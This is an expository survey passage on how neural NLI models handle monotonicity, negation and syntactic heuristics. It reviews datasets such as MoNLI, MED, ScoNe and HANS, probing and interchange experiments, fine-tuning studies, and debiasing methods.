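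Many words besides "not" create downward contexts. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, list verbs such as "deny", nouns such as "lack", adverbs such as "hardly", the preposition "without" and conditionals. The conditional "If a musician calls, the judge will answer", for example, entails "If a violinist calls, the judge will answer". *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) quotes the computational linguist Bill MacCartney, who found constructions that are not upward monotone "surprisingly widespread". It also notes that linguists still disagree on how to classify "only" and "many", so some labels depend on a choice of theory.

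### Projecting a word relation through a sentence

MacCartney and Christopher Manning applied these ideas to NLI in a procedure based on natural logic, which draws inferences directly from sentences without translating them into formulas. In brief, it works like this:

1. Break the difference between premise and hypothesis into single edits, such as replacing one word.
2. Find the relation between the old word and the new one.
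3. Project that relation through the context, which means keeping its direction in an upward context and reversing it in a downward one.
4. Combine the results of all the edits.

"Every" is a good example because its first argument, the noun that follows it, is a downward context, while its second, the rest of the sentence, is an upward one. The premise "Every musician owns a violin" therefore entails the hypothesis "Every violinist owns an instrument".

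| Edit | The new word is | Context | Does the entailment hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "musician" becomes "violinist" | more specific | Downward | Yes |
| "violin" becomes "instrument" | more general | Upward | Yes |

Both edits preserve the truth, so the premise entails the hypothesis. A program that assumed upward contexts everywhere would reject the first edit.

Other determiners have other patterns, which Yanaka and colleagues set out in a table. Here is part of it:

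| Determiner | First argument | Second argument |
|---|---|---|
| every, each, all | Downward | Upward |
| some, a, several | Upward | Upward |
| no, few, at most three | Downward | Downward |
| most, the, both | Neither | Upward |
| exactly three | Neither | Neither |

A second downward operator reverses the direction again. "Not every violinist slept" entails "Not every musician slept", because "not" reverses the downward context that "every" creates. A word's context is downward if an odd number of downward operators apply to it and upward if the number is even, as long as none of the surrounding contexts is non-monotone. A model therefore has to work out each operator's scope, meaning the words it applies to, rather than just check whether the sentence contains "not".

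### Pairs with and without "not"

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built the Monotonicity NLI dataset (MoNLI) to test whether models can combine word relations with negation. Like Glockner and colleagues, they replaced one word in SNLI sentences, but with a hypernym or hyponym instead of a synonym or mutually exclusive word.

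They chose a noun in each sentence, looked up its hypernyms and hyponyms in WordNet, and substituted those that occur in SNLI's training data and gave a natural sentence. Each substitution produced two pairs, one in each order. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails the same sentence with "flowers" instead of "plants", and the reverse pair is neutral. Half the pairs are therefore entailments, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

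In 1,476 of the pairs, no downward operator applies to the noun. In the other 1,202, the noun is in the scope of "not". Geiger and colleagues tested four models trained on SNLI:

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | Expected with "not" if the model ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 35.4% |
| BiLSTM (reads in both directions) | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 26.8% |
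| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 13.4% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 5.6% |

The last column is 100 minus each model's score on the half of the dataset without negation. A model that ignores "not" should score about this much on the negated half if the word pairs are equally hard in both halves, because it gets a negated pair wrong whenever it would have got the same pair right without the negation. BERT comes close to this prediction, while ESIM scores well above it, so ESIM's answers were less regular.

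BERT's 2.2% accuracy on the negated pairs is evidence of word knowledge, because a model that could not distinguish the more general word from the more specific one would score about 50%. To get nearly all of the pairs wrong, BERT had to detect the direction of the word relation in nearly every pair and then label the pair as if "not" were absent. Some of this apparent knowledge could be frequency bias, which would produce the same pattern.

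The training data explain why BERT learned so little about "not". Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000, but adding it to the training data barely changed the results. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MultiNLI's training set, such as the one from "No racin' on the Range" to "No horse racing is allowed on the Range". Negation is fairly common in MultiNLI, but the label hardly ever depends on negation reversing a word relation.

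### Fine-tuning on some nouns and testing on others

Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 1,002 of the negated pairs and held out the other 200. The two groups share no substituted words. The training pairs involve words such as "person", "instrument" and "food", and the held-out pairs involve words such as "dog", "building" and "ball". Memorizing a label for each word pair in training would therefore not help a model label the held-out pairs.

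| Model | Held-out negated pairs | SNLI before | SNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 95.5% | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 93.5% | 81.6% | 74.6% |
| ESIM | 96.2% | 87.9% | 56.9% |
| BERT | 90.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

All four models learned to label negated pairs containing new nouns, but only BERT did so without losing accuracy on SNLI. A thousand examples were enough to correct BERT's earlier failure, so its training data must have been the main cause.

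However, the test's 200 pairs are based on only six nouns, and 152 of the pairs use "dog" or "building". All the pairs used for fine-tuning and testing are also negated, so a model could pass by choosing "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more specific word, without checking for "not". BERT's steady score on SNLI is some evidence that it didn't do this, but few SNLI pairs differ only in a hypernym.

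To find out where the word knowledge came from, Geiger and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without SNLI and then without any pretraining. (ESIM's pretraining consists of ready-made word vectors.)

| Training before the negated pairs | BERT | ESIM |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and SNLI | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| Pretraining only | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| None | 62.3% | 35.5% |

The models did well without SNLI training but badly without pretraining. They evidently learned that dogs are animals from unlabelled text, because they could not have learned it from a thousand pairs about other nouns. BERT's 62.3% is somewhat above chance, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to accidental patterns in the dataset. These versions are weak evidence about reversal, though, because the models without SNLI training never saw a labelled pair without negation and so had nothing to reverse.

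### Looking for the procedure inside BERT

A program can solve MoNLI by finding the relation between the two words, reversing it if the sentence contains "not", and returning the result. Geiger and colleagues looked for signs that the fine-tuned BERT works the same way, storing the word relation somewhere and using it to produce the answer.

They examined three internal vectors in each of BERT's 12 layers, one for each of the two substituted words and one for a marker at the start of the input, for a total of 36. First they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the word relation or the correct answer from each vector. They also trained the probes on random labels, because a probe that can learn those may be memorizing examples.

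The probes could read the word relation from every vector except the marker's vectors in the first two layers, and the correct answer from every vector except the marker's vectors in the first four. In the third and fourth layers, then, the marker's vector contained the word relation but not yet a clear answer, as one would expect if BERT worked out the relation first. But probes only detect information, and BERT might never use what they find.

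To test whether BERT uses it, Geiger and colleagues copied a vector from one example into another and checked whether the answer changed as the program predicts. For example, a negated pair with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis is an entailment. Another pair has "pugs" in the premise and the more general word "dogs" in the hypothesis. If the copied vector carries the word relation, copying it from the second pair into the first should change the first pair's answer to "neutral".

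They did this for every pair of MoNLI examples, about seven million in all, at the location that had looked most promising in a smaller trial, the third-layer vector of the substituted word in the hypothesis. They then searched for groups of examples in which every exchange had the predicted effect. The four largest they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the exchanges had affected the answers at random, even one group of more than 20 would have been extremely unlikely.

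BERT therefore uses a stored word relation for some groups of nouns, but the largest group found covers less than 4% of MoNLI and 13 of its 69 hyponyms. Larger groups may exist, because the researchers fully tested only one location in BERT and their search method does not guarantee finding the largest group. Still, the experiment does not show that BERT applies one general procedure to all nouns.

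### Other downward contexts

"Not" is the only downward operator in MoNLI. Yanaka and colleagues had already built a more varied test, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), which includes determiners, conditionals and words such as "hardly". A program marked the phrases in ordinary sentences as upward or downward, and crowd workers then made a marked phrase more specific. The original sentence should entail the new one if the phrase is in a downward context, but not if it is in an upward one.

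Three workers then judged each of the 15,339 resulting pairs. The researchers kept only the 3,354 on which all three agreed with the calculated label, so they removed many pairs that people find unnatural or difficult. After they added reversed pairs and examples from linguistics publications and older test sets, MED had 1,820 upward, 3,270 downward and 292 non-monotone pairs.

These classes describe the position of the edit, because one sentence can contain both kinds of context. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) compared an automatic tagger with MED's classes. The tagger matched MED on 88% of the pairs when it tagged the edited position, but on 81% when it assigned one class to the whole sentence.

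| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | – | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 66.1% | 42.1% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |
| BERT | MultiNLI and HELP | 76.0% | 70.3% |

KIM, which uses WordNet, scored about 8 points higher than ESIM on upward pairs and 15 points lower on downward pairs. Adding information about word relations can evidently make a model less accurate if the model doesn't also reverse those relations where it should.

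Only 477 of the downward pairs in MED depend on a word relation. Most of the others add or remove a modifier, as in "I never had a girlfriend before" and "I never had a girlfriend taller than me before". BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 46.1% on the downward pairs that depend on a word relation and 18.8% on the rest. The model probably labeled longer, more detailed hypotheses as not entailed, which is usually right in an upward context.

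HELP, in the last row, is a set of about 36,000 automatically generated monotonicity examples, more than half of them downward. Adding it to the training data raised BERT's downward score by 47.5 points and lowered its upward score by 6.7. When Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on only one direction from HELP, it got better at that direction and worse at the other, so it may have been learning a bias toward one direction instead of what each operator does.

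"Few" is a downward operator, while "a few" is upward. Every model got the same 148 downward pairs with "few" wrong. Replacing "few" with "a few" or deleting it should change the correct answers, but BERT's answers stayed the same.

### When two negations apply

MED also has 240 pairs in which two downward operators cancel each other out. BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell from 74.2% to 28.7% when HELP was added to its training data. Before that, BERT could get them right by ignoring both operators, but afterward it seems to have reversed the direction of entailment once instead of twice.

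*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests this more carefully by turning each negated MoNLI pair into a set of six. The six versions differ in how many negations they contain and how many apply to the replaced noun. The table illustrates them with the sentence about the judge, and each hypothesis is the same sentence with "violinist" as the replacement noun. DeBERTa, a later model similar to BERT, had already been fine-tuned on MultiNLI and two other NLI datasets. The last column is for OpenAI's InstructGPT with the best of the paper's prompts.

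| Premise | DeBERTa | DeBERTa, also trained on MoNLI | DeBERTa, also trained on MED | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge paid a musician. | 82.0% | 96.2% | 84.8% | 99% |
| The judge, who was not tired, paid a musician. | 86.0% | 87.5% | 83.5% | 97% |
| The judge, who was not tired and not late, paid a musician. | 81.5% | 99.5% | 82.0% | 98% |
| The judge did not pay a musician. | 5.0% | 100% | 99.5% | 69% |
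| The judge, who was not tired, did not pay a musician. | 5.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 43% |
| There is no way that the judge did not pay a musician. | 91.0% | 8.9% | 58.9% | 89% |

Without extra training, DeBERTa answered as if the negations were not there. After training on MoNLI, it reversed the relation when one negation applied to the noun and usually ignored negations elsewhere in the sentence. This answers one doubt about the earlier fine-tuning experiment, that the model might have learned to reverse every pair, because such a model would have failed the first three rows. But DeBERTa also reversed the relation when two negations applied, although the second cancels the first, and scored 8.9% on those examples.

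Training on ScoNe's own examples raised DeBERTa's score to 100% on all six versions, with nouns it had not seen in training. The models tested in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (2020) could also learn a pattern from examples, but none consistently handled embedded clauses two levels deeper than those in its training data.

InstructGPT averaged 82%, compared with the 67% that a program ignoring negation would average. The model's two lowest scores were on the versions in which exactly one negation applies. She et al. also had it complete short stories, such as one in which Glen, who is not a fan of learning math, finds out that his new school requires calculus. Its continuations fit the story 92% of the time without examples in the prompt and 95% with them. Some of its errors on the NLI pairs therefore probably came from the unfamiliar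 format rather than a general inability to understand "not".

### Separating the context from the words

An error on a downward pair could come from misjudging either the context or the relation between the words. Rozanova and colleagues built NLI-XY to distinguish these two causes. They took sentences from MED and HELP with a gap in each, such as "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast", and filled the gap with each word of a pair, such as "fruit" and "raspberries". Each example has separate labels for the context, the word relation and the entailment that follows from them.

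They trained probes to predict the first two labels from a model's vectors for the inserted words. BART, in the table, is another pretrained model.

| Model | Context | Word relation | Accuracy on NLI-XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 59% | 84% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 84% | 76% | 80.7% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 70% | 64% | 60.6% |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 73% | 70% | 79.3% |
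| BERT, SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49.1% |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 73% | 51% | 44.8% |

The first two columns have different baselines. Always choosing the most common label would score 51% on context, since the test data have about as many upward contexts as downward ones, and 40% on word relation, which has three possible values. Compared with these baselines, RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI represented word relations clearly and contexts only weakly.

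Rozanova and colleagues mapped errors by context and word pair, and found that the models trained on MultiNLI consistently treated downward contexts as upward. A model that did this everywhere but judged every word relation correctly would score 60% on the test data, close to the scores of RoBERTa and BART without training on HELP. The total scores alone aren't enough to identify this error, because a program that always answered "non-entailment" would score about the same.

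BERT showed the opposite pattern. The probe could identify the context from BERT's vectors fairly well, yet BERT scored below 50% on NLI-XY, probably because it represented the word relations poorly or didn't use the information in its vectors.

Models can learn monotonicity from ordinary text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) trained language models on text with no sentences containing words such as "any" and "ever". These words are typical of downward contexts (people say "didn't ever pay" but not "ever paid"), so they might have been the main clue to monotonicity. Probes could still distinguish upward from downward contexts in these models. RoBERTa's weak result may therefore reflect what fine-tuning on MultiNLI preserves, although the two studies used different models.

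### Changing one part and checking the answer

To find out which information the models use, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, changed the input and counted how often the answer changed. They replaced either the context or the word pair in NLI-XY examples. Some replacements should change the answer, and a good model would respond to all of them. The others should make no difference, and a good model would ignore them. These are the results for the word pairs:

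| Model | Answer changes when it should | Answer changes when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 35.0% | 34.1% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 75.4% | 27.6% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 61.8% | 34.2% |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 76.6% | 26.8% |

BERT changed its answer almost as often for irrelevant replacements as for relevant ones. RoBERTa and BART responded to word relations, and training on HELP made them do so more reliably. RoBERTa's probing score for word relations, however, fell from 84% to 76% after that training, so a model can evidently make better use of information that is harder for a probe to read.

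All the models trained only on the large benchmarks usually failed to change their answers when the researchers changed the context. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI changed its answer no more often for relevant replacements than for irrelevant ones. Another RoBERTa model, trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and two other datasets, was also among the least sensitive to context, so more ordinary NLI data did not solve the problem.

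Training on HELP made RoBERTa and BART the most sensitive to context, but it also lowered their accuracy on MultiNLI. With neutral and contradiction merged into one label, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 66.8%, and BART's from 94.0% to 80.2%. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that discouraging a model from using shortcuts may lower its benchmark scores. The models may also have partly forgotten how to label ordinary pairs, as ESIM did after training on MoNLI.

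### Negation in large language models

Early chat models had trouble with downward contexts too. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and similar models had low accuracy on a set of simple inferences that includes the step from "Jack isn't an animal" to "Jack isn't a dog".

The best models of 2025 handle at least one kind of downward inference almost perfectly. The syllogism about violinists, musicians and judges in the previous section depends on one, the step from "No musicians are judges" to "No violinists are judges". Many valid syllogisms need such a step, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's near-perfect score in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* means it got nearly all of them right. However, five of the 14 models scored below 70%, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 51.9%. Syllogisms are also easier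 than MoNLI in one respect, because they state the word relation, which a model has to supply itself in MoNLI.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, examined how smaller models process "not" when the words stay the same. Their prompts give one or three statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model has to answer that the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. The researchers propose that models compute

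r = m · p₁ · p₂

where m is 1 if a statement and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise, and p₁ and p₂ are 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one. The claim is true if r is 1, false if r is −1 and undetermined if r is 0.

With three statements, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant statement affected Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant one. Doan and colleagues then swapped small parts of the models' vectors, a more precise version of the method that Geiger and colleagues had used on BERT. When they swapped the part that represents whether the claim is negated, the answer changed as the formula predicts in at least 88% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Phi-4 Mini.

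The product p₁ · p₂ also makes two negations cancel, which DeBERTa failed to learn from MoNLI. But here the negations are in separate sentences and the events either match exactly or not at all, so the models never have to reverse the relation between a general and a specific word. Four of the seven models that Doan and colleagues tried scored below 60% when the events did not match.

Some small models still have difficulty recognizing the scope of a negation, which is the part of a sentence it applies to. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave Qwen3-4B ten solved examples and then asked it to identify the scope. It was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the scope, 32.6% when it had to give only the last word, and never when it had to mark each word with a 0 or a 1. The task is the same in all three formats,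 so the low scores partly measure how well the model follows an output format from examples alone.

The older tests are now largely too easy for fine-tuned classifiers. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, found that BERT and RoBERTa scored above 99% on several parts of the negated MoNLI pairs and ScoNe after training on them. They therefore trained the models on SNLI instead, so that the tests would still show differences.

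Outside NLI, newer models still make basic mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent open and closed models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models gave the same answer as they had without "not", such as "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. The strong association between Spain and Madrid competes with the negation, whereas the invented places in Doan and colleagues' prompts have no such association.

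## What a failure says about what the model has learned

Suppose that a model accepts the inference from "The judge paid the violinist" to "The violinist paid the judge". There are at least four possible explanations:

- Missing information: the model can't tell from the premise who paid.
- Unused information: the model can tell who paid, but ignores this when it judges entailment.
- Unrewarding data: the model could label its training examples correctly without checking who did what, so it never had to learn to check.
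- A faulty test: the label is wrong, people would make the same mistake, or the sentence is hard for some reason unrelated to the ability being tested.

More than one explanation for a failure can be true. For example, a model often leaves information unused because its training data doesn't reward using it. In that case, training on examples that require the information should solve the problem, whereas a model with some other obstacle would still not use it.

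| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The model fails other tests that need the same information, and new training examples help only slowly or only on the constructions they contain. |
| Unused information | The model passes another test that needs the information, or did better on this one before fine-tuning. |
| Unrewarding data | A few new training examples bring a large improvement, even on constructions they don't contain. |
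| Faulty test | People fail too, a few crude rules pass, or another test of the same ability gives a different result. |

### Retraining on a few examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, give a procedure for making some of the distinctions in this table. They take a model trained on an ordinary benchmark, train it further on a few examples from a challenge set, and test it on both datasets. If it now does well on both, the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself has a weakness. If the score on the original benchmark falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, for example because their labels are distributed differently.

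"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" further trained models on a small number of examples from each of five stress tests by Naik and colleagues. In one test, the hypothesis ends with the irrelevant phrase "and true is true", which reduces its word overlap with the premise. Training ESIM on a hundred of these examples closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on this test and on MultiNLI. On a test with misspelled words, further training barely helped.

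A hundred examples also closed the whole gap on a test of numerical reasoning, but ESIM's MultiNLI score fell substantially. ESIM probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules score above 80% on this test. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are neutral.

The result for "and true is true" may have an equally simple cause, since ESIM only had to learn to ignore a fixed phrase. A quick recovery is better evidence of a gap in the training data if the model also improves on sentences unlike the ones it was just trained on.

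### Whether the information is there

McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT's original score of 0% on subject–object swaps means it can't tell subjects from objects, because Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that the same version of BERT does well on subject–verb agreement. To choose "is" over "are" in "The judge who paid the violinists is asleep", a model has to connect the verb with "judge", although "violinists" is closer. McCoy and colleagues also think fine-tuning on MultiNLI, which is tiny compared with BERT's pretraining data, is unlikely to have removed this ability.

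Correct subject-verb agreement is weaker evidence that a model can interpret passives. In "The senators were helped by the managers", the verb agrees with "senators", but the managers did the helping. A model could choose "were" correctly without identifying who helped whom.

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, compared RoBERTa-large on the same task before and after fine-tuning. To have the pretrained model label pairs without any NLI training, they gave it the premise as a question, followed by a blank and the hypothesis, and compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the blank. They then fine-tuned it on 512 MultiNLI examples per label.

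| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| After fine-tuning with a penalty | 82.7% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at MultiNLI and worse at HANS. Its accuracy on the lexical overlap set fell below 10% for non-entailments and reached 100% for entailments. The model therefore had some useful information about structure but stopped using it.

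The penalty in the last row discourages the model from moving far from its pretrained weights. Training minimizes

L = α · L_FT + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_FT is the ordinary training error, θᵢ is a weight in the model, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and α and λ control the strength of the penalty. This recovered most of the loss on HANS for less than two points on MultiNLI. The penalty adds no information about syntax, so it must have preserved something the model already had. But 62.6% is not far above chance, so RoBERTa's grasp of these constructions was limited to begin with, at least when prompted in this way.

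### Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples, equal to about 8% of the original training set. The new examples came from the same thirty templates as HANS but repeated none of its sentence pairs. BERT, ESIM and SPINN then did very well on HANS. Decomposable Attention still did badly wherever the answer depends on word order, which it can't represent.

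ESIM and Decomposable Attention had nearly identical scores before retraining, but the experiment shows that they failed for different reasons. Decomposable Attention had no access to word order, while ESIM had access to it but needed training examples that made it useful. Retraining also lowered Decomposable Attention's MultiNLI score from 72.4% to 66.0%, while BERT's and ESIM's rose slightly. Decomposable Attention's score may have fallen because it could only fit the new examples by becoming less likely to predict entailment for overlapping sentences in general.

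To check whether the models had only memorized the thirty templates, McCoy and colleagues also left some templates out of the added data and tested on those. BERT did well on sentences that begin with an adverb, where it has to distinguish "certainly" from "probably", but it scored 0% on valid passives. Before retraining, it had accepted every passive pair. The added data still contained invalid passives, so BERT had probably learned to reject any pair with a passive premise.

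BERT was also tested on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparatives, a construction HANS lacks. Retraining on the HANS-like examples greatly improved BERT's accuracy on the short comparatives and modestly improved it on the long ones. The benefit may have depended on length because most HANS sentences are short. BERT had evidently learned something more general than the templates, but not a rule it could apply to sentences of any length.

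### Small doses of one construction

The 30,000 examples show that BERT can learn these constructions, but not whether it had to learn them from scratch. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, by Min, McCoy and colleagues, tests this. If BERT didn't learn the necessary syntax in pretraining, it should need many examples of each construction, and learning one should hardly help with the others. If BERT has the syntax but couldn't learn from MultiNLI that syntax matters for inference, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on several.

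Min et al. (2020) made new examples from MultiNLI by swapping subjects and objects. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled it non-entailed. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data. Some labels were wrong because a swap can preserve the meaning, as when a buyer met a seller and so the seller also met the buyer. Even so, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%.

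| Non-entailments in HANS | No added pairs | With added swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swaps | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clauses ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 33% | 83% |
| Clauses after verbs ("The managers heard the secretary resigned") | 2% | 50% |
| Passives | 1% | 13% |

BERT got 53% of subject-object swaps right with 101 added training pairs, and all of them with 405, about 0.1% of the training data. It also improved on prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which can't come from memorizing the new construction, so BERT must already have had some information about those structures. Shuffling the words at random instead of swapping subjects and objects brought no improvement, so the added pairs had to be informative about syntax.

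Accuracy on the non-entailments in the full lexical overlap set rose from 28% to 73%. Accuracy on the entailments fell from 96%, and the best model ended up about equally accurate on both. BERT had therefore become more likely to label overlapping sentences as non-entailments. But it gained more accuracy on the non-entailments than it lost on the entailments, so it also became better at telling the two apart.

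Passives are the main exception. Swaps raised accuracy on them to only 13%, and adding passives left it at 1%. Min, McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack the relevant information here and need far more examples. That would fit its success after the larger retraining, which included about a thousand valid and a thousand invalid passives. But Denning and colleagues found that one of BERT's attention heads distinguished givers from recipients fairly well across many structures, so BERT may have partial information about roles that is difficult to apply to passives.

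### Why identical training runs disagree

McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 versions of BERT. On MultiNLI, two versions gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. But on HANS's lexical overlap set, their accuracy on the non-entailments ranged from 5% to 55%. Every version correctly labeled at least 93% of the entailments in that set, so the best ones weren't just labeling more examples "non-entailment".

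The versions had the same pretrained weights and training examples, so neither can explain why one did better than another. A model that uses some syntax and one that relies on overlap score almost equally well on MultiNLI, so training on it apparently does little to favor one rule over the other. Small random differences in training, such as the order of the examples, then determine which rule a model learns.

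*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 versions as two groups, one that uses syntactic features and one that behaves much like a bag of words. It cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that these groups occupy separate regions of the "loss landscape", the surface that gives a model's training error for every setting of its weights. Training moves a model downhill on this surface, and the two groups end up in different valleys. Both valleys are about equally deep, so further training on MultiNLI would do little to move a model out of the bag-of-words valley.

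McCoy, Min and Linzen propose reducing the variation either by using models with a stronger built-in preference for syntactic rules or by using training data that covers more constructions. They note that people converge on similar grammars despite hearing different sentences as children.

### How unrewarding MultiNLI is

The amount and quality of pretraining affect how much a model can learn from the few useful examples in MultiNLI. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) counts 727 training examples that resemble the difficult HANS cases, 85% of which involve lexical overlap. It attributes RoBERTa's higher HANS scores to generalizing better from these rare examples. In line with this, more pretraining helped mainly on the HANS lexical overlap set, which most of the rare examples resemble.

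This may also explain why RoBERTa-large, with an ordinary output layer, scored only 52.6% on HANS after fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, according to Utama and colleagues. Pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic are so rare in MultiNLI that a sample of that size, 1,536 pairs in total, would contain about one. RoBERTa-large scored 80.0% when Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained it on all of MultiNLI for *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*.

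Sentence structure helps a model predict the right label in a small share of MultiNLI's training examples. A model with better pretraining needs fewer of these examples to learn to use structure.

### Whether HANS is at fault

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) raises the possibility that HANS exaggerates the problem. It reports that models fine-tuned on MultiNLI correctly classified 56.2% of HANS's high-overlap non-entailments, but 93.6% of the MultiNLI non-entailments in which over 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably", so some of the failures may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

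That is a fair warning about the size of the problem, but the 93.6% may overstate the model's ability. Many of MultiNLI's non-entailed pairs with high overlap contain an easy clue, such as a "not" that the hypothesis lacks. An overlap of 80% also allows the hypothesis to include a new word that reveals the answer. Swaps use ordinary grammar, and the linguists scored 97% on HANS, so a faulty test is unlikely to explain the failures on swaps. A faulty test is a more plausible explanation for failures on sentences that also confuse people.

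### Remedies that use the same examples

Some methods change how a model learns from MultiNLI without adding any examples. They are useful as diagnostics because they can't teach a model constructions that the data don't contain.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues describe two methods, both of which start with a deliberately crude model that sees only a shortcut, such as the amount of word overlap. In reweighting, each training example has the weight 1 − b, where b is the probability that the crude model assigns to the correct label. Examples that the shortcut already solves therefore count for little. In a product of experts, the main model trains as part of a team whose combined prediction is

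p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p and b are the two models' probabilities for the three labels, and softmax rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. Suppose the crude model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each, while the main model gives all three labels the same probability. The combined prediction is then also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If "entailment" is correct, the error is small and the main model learns little. If "neutral" is correct, the error is large, which pushes the main model to use information that the shortcut misses. After training, the main model is used without the crude one.

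*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for shortcuts. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns from unlabelled MultiNLI examples and writes each as a short code test, such as whether more than half the words overlap. The program keeps patterns that are associated with a label, rewrites examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and checks whether the classifier becomes less confident in the associated label. Of the ten patterns that reached this stage, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it was strongly associated with contradiction, so finding a shortcut in the data does not prove that a model uses it.

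These are BERT's results on HANS's non-entailments with a product of experts based on the confirmed patterns. Each result is the average and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Set | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 54.3% ± 18.9 |
| Subsequence | 1.4% ± 1.2 | 15.3% ± 2.7 |
| Constituent | 5.3% ± 0.9 | 29.0% ± 1.9 |

The overall score rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, which implies that BERT still labeled about 95% of the entailments correctly. It therefore learned a real distinction from the same MultiNLI examples, so missing information can't fully explain its low score on lexical overlap. The results still varied widely between runs, and the subsequence score remained very low. A variant that also rebalances the training groups raised it only to 19.3%. Overlap describes the subsequence heuristic only crudely, and so few training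 pairs contradict the heuristic that reweighting has little to emphasize.

Gao and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model which rule to follow. Their method, Contrastive Prior Steering, uses one statement of the right principle for a task and one of a tempting but misleading principle. Training minimizes

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where L₀ is the ordinary error, L₊ is the error when the prompt includes the right principle, and L₋ is the error when it includes the misleading one. The minus sign discourages the model from reaching the correct label by way of the wrong principle.

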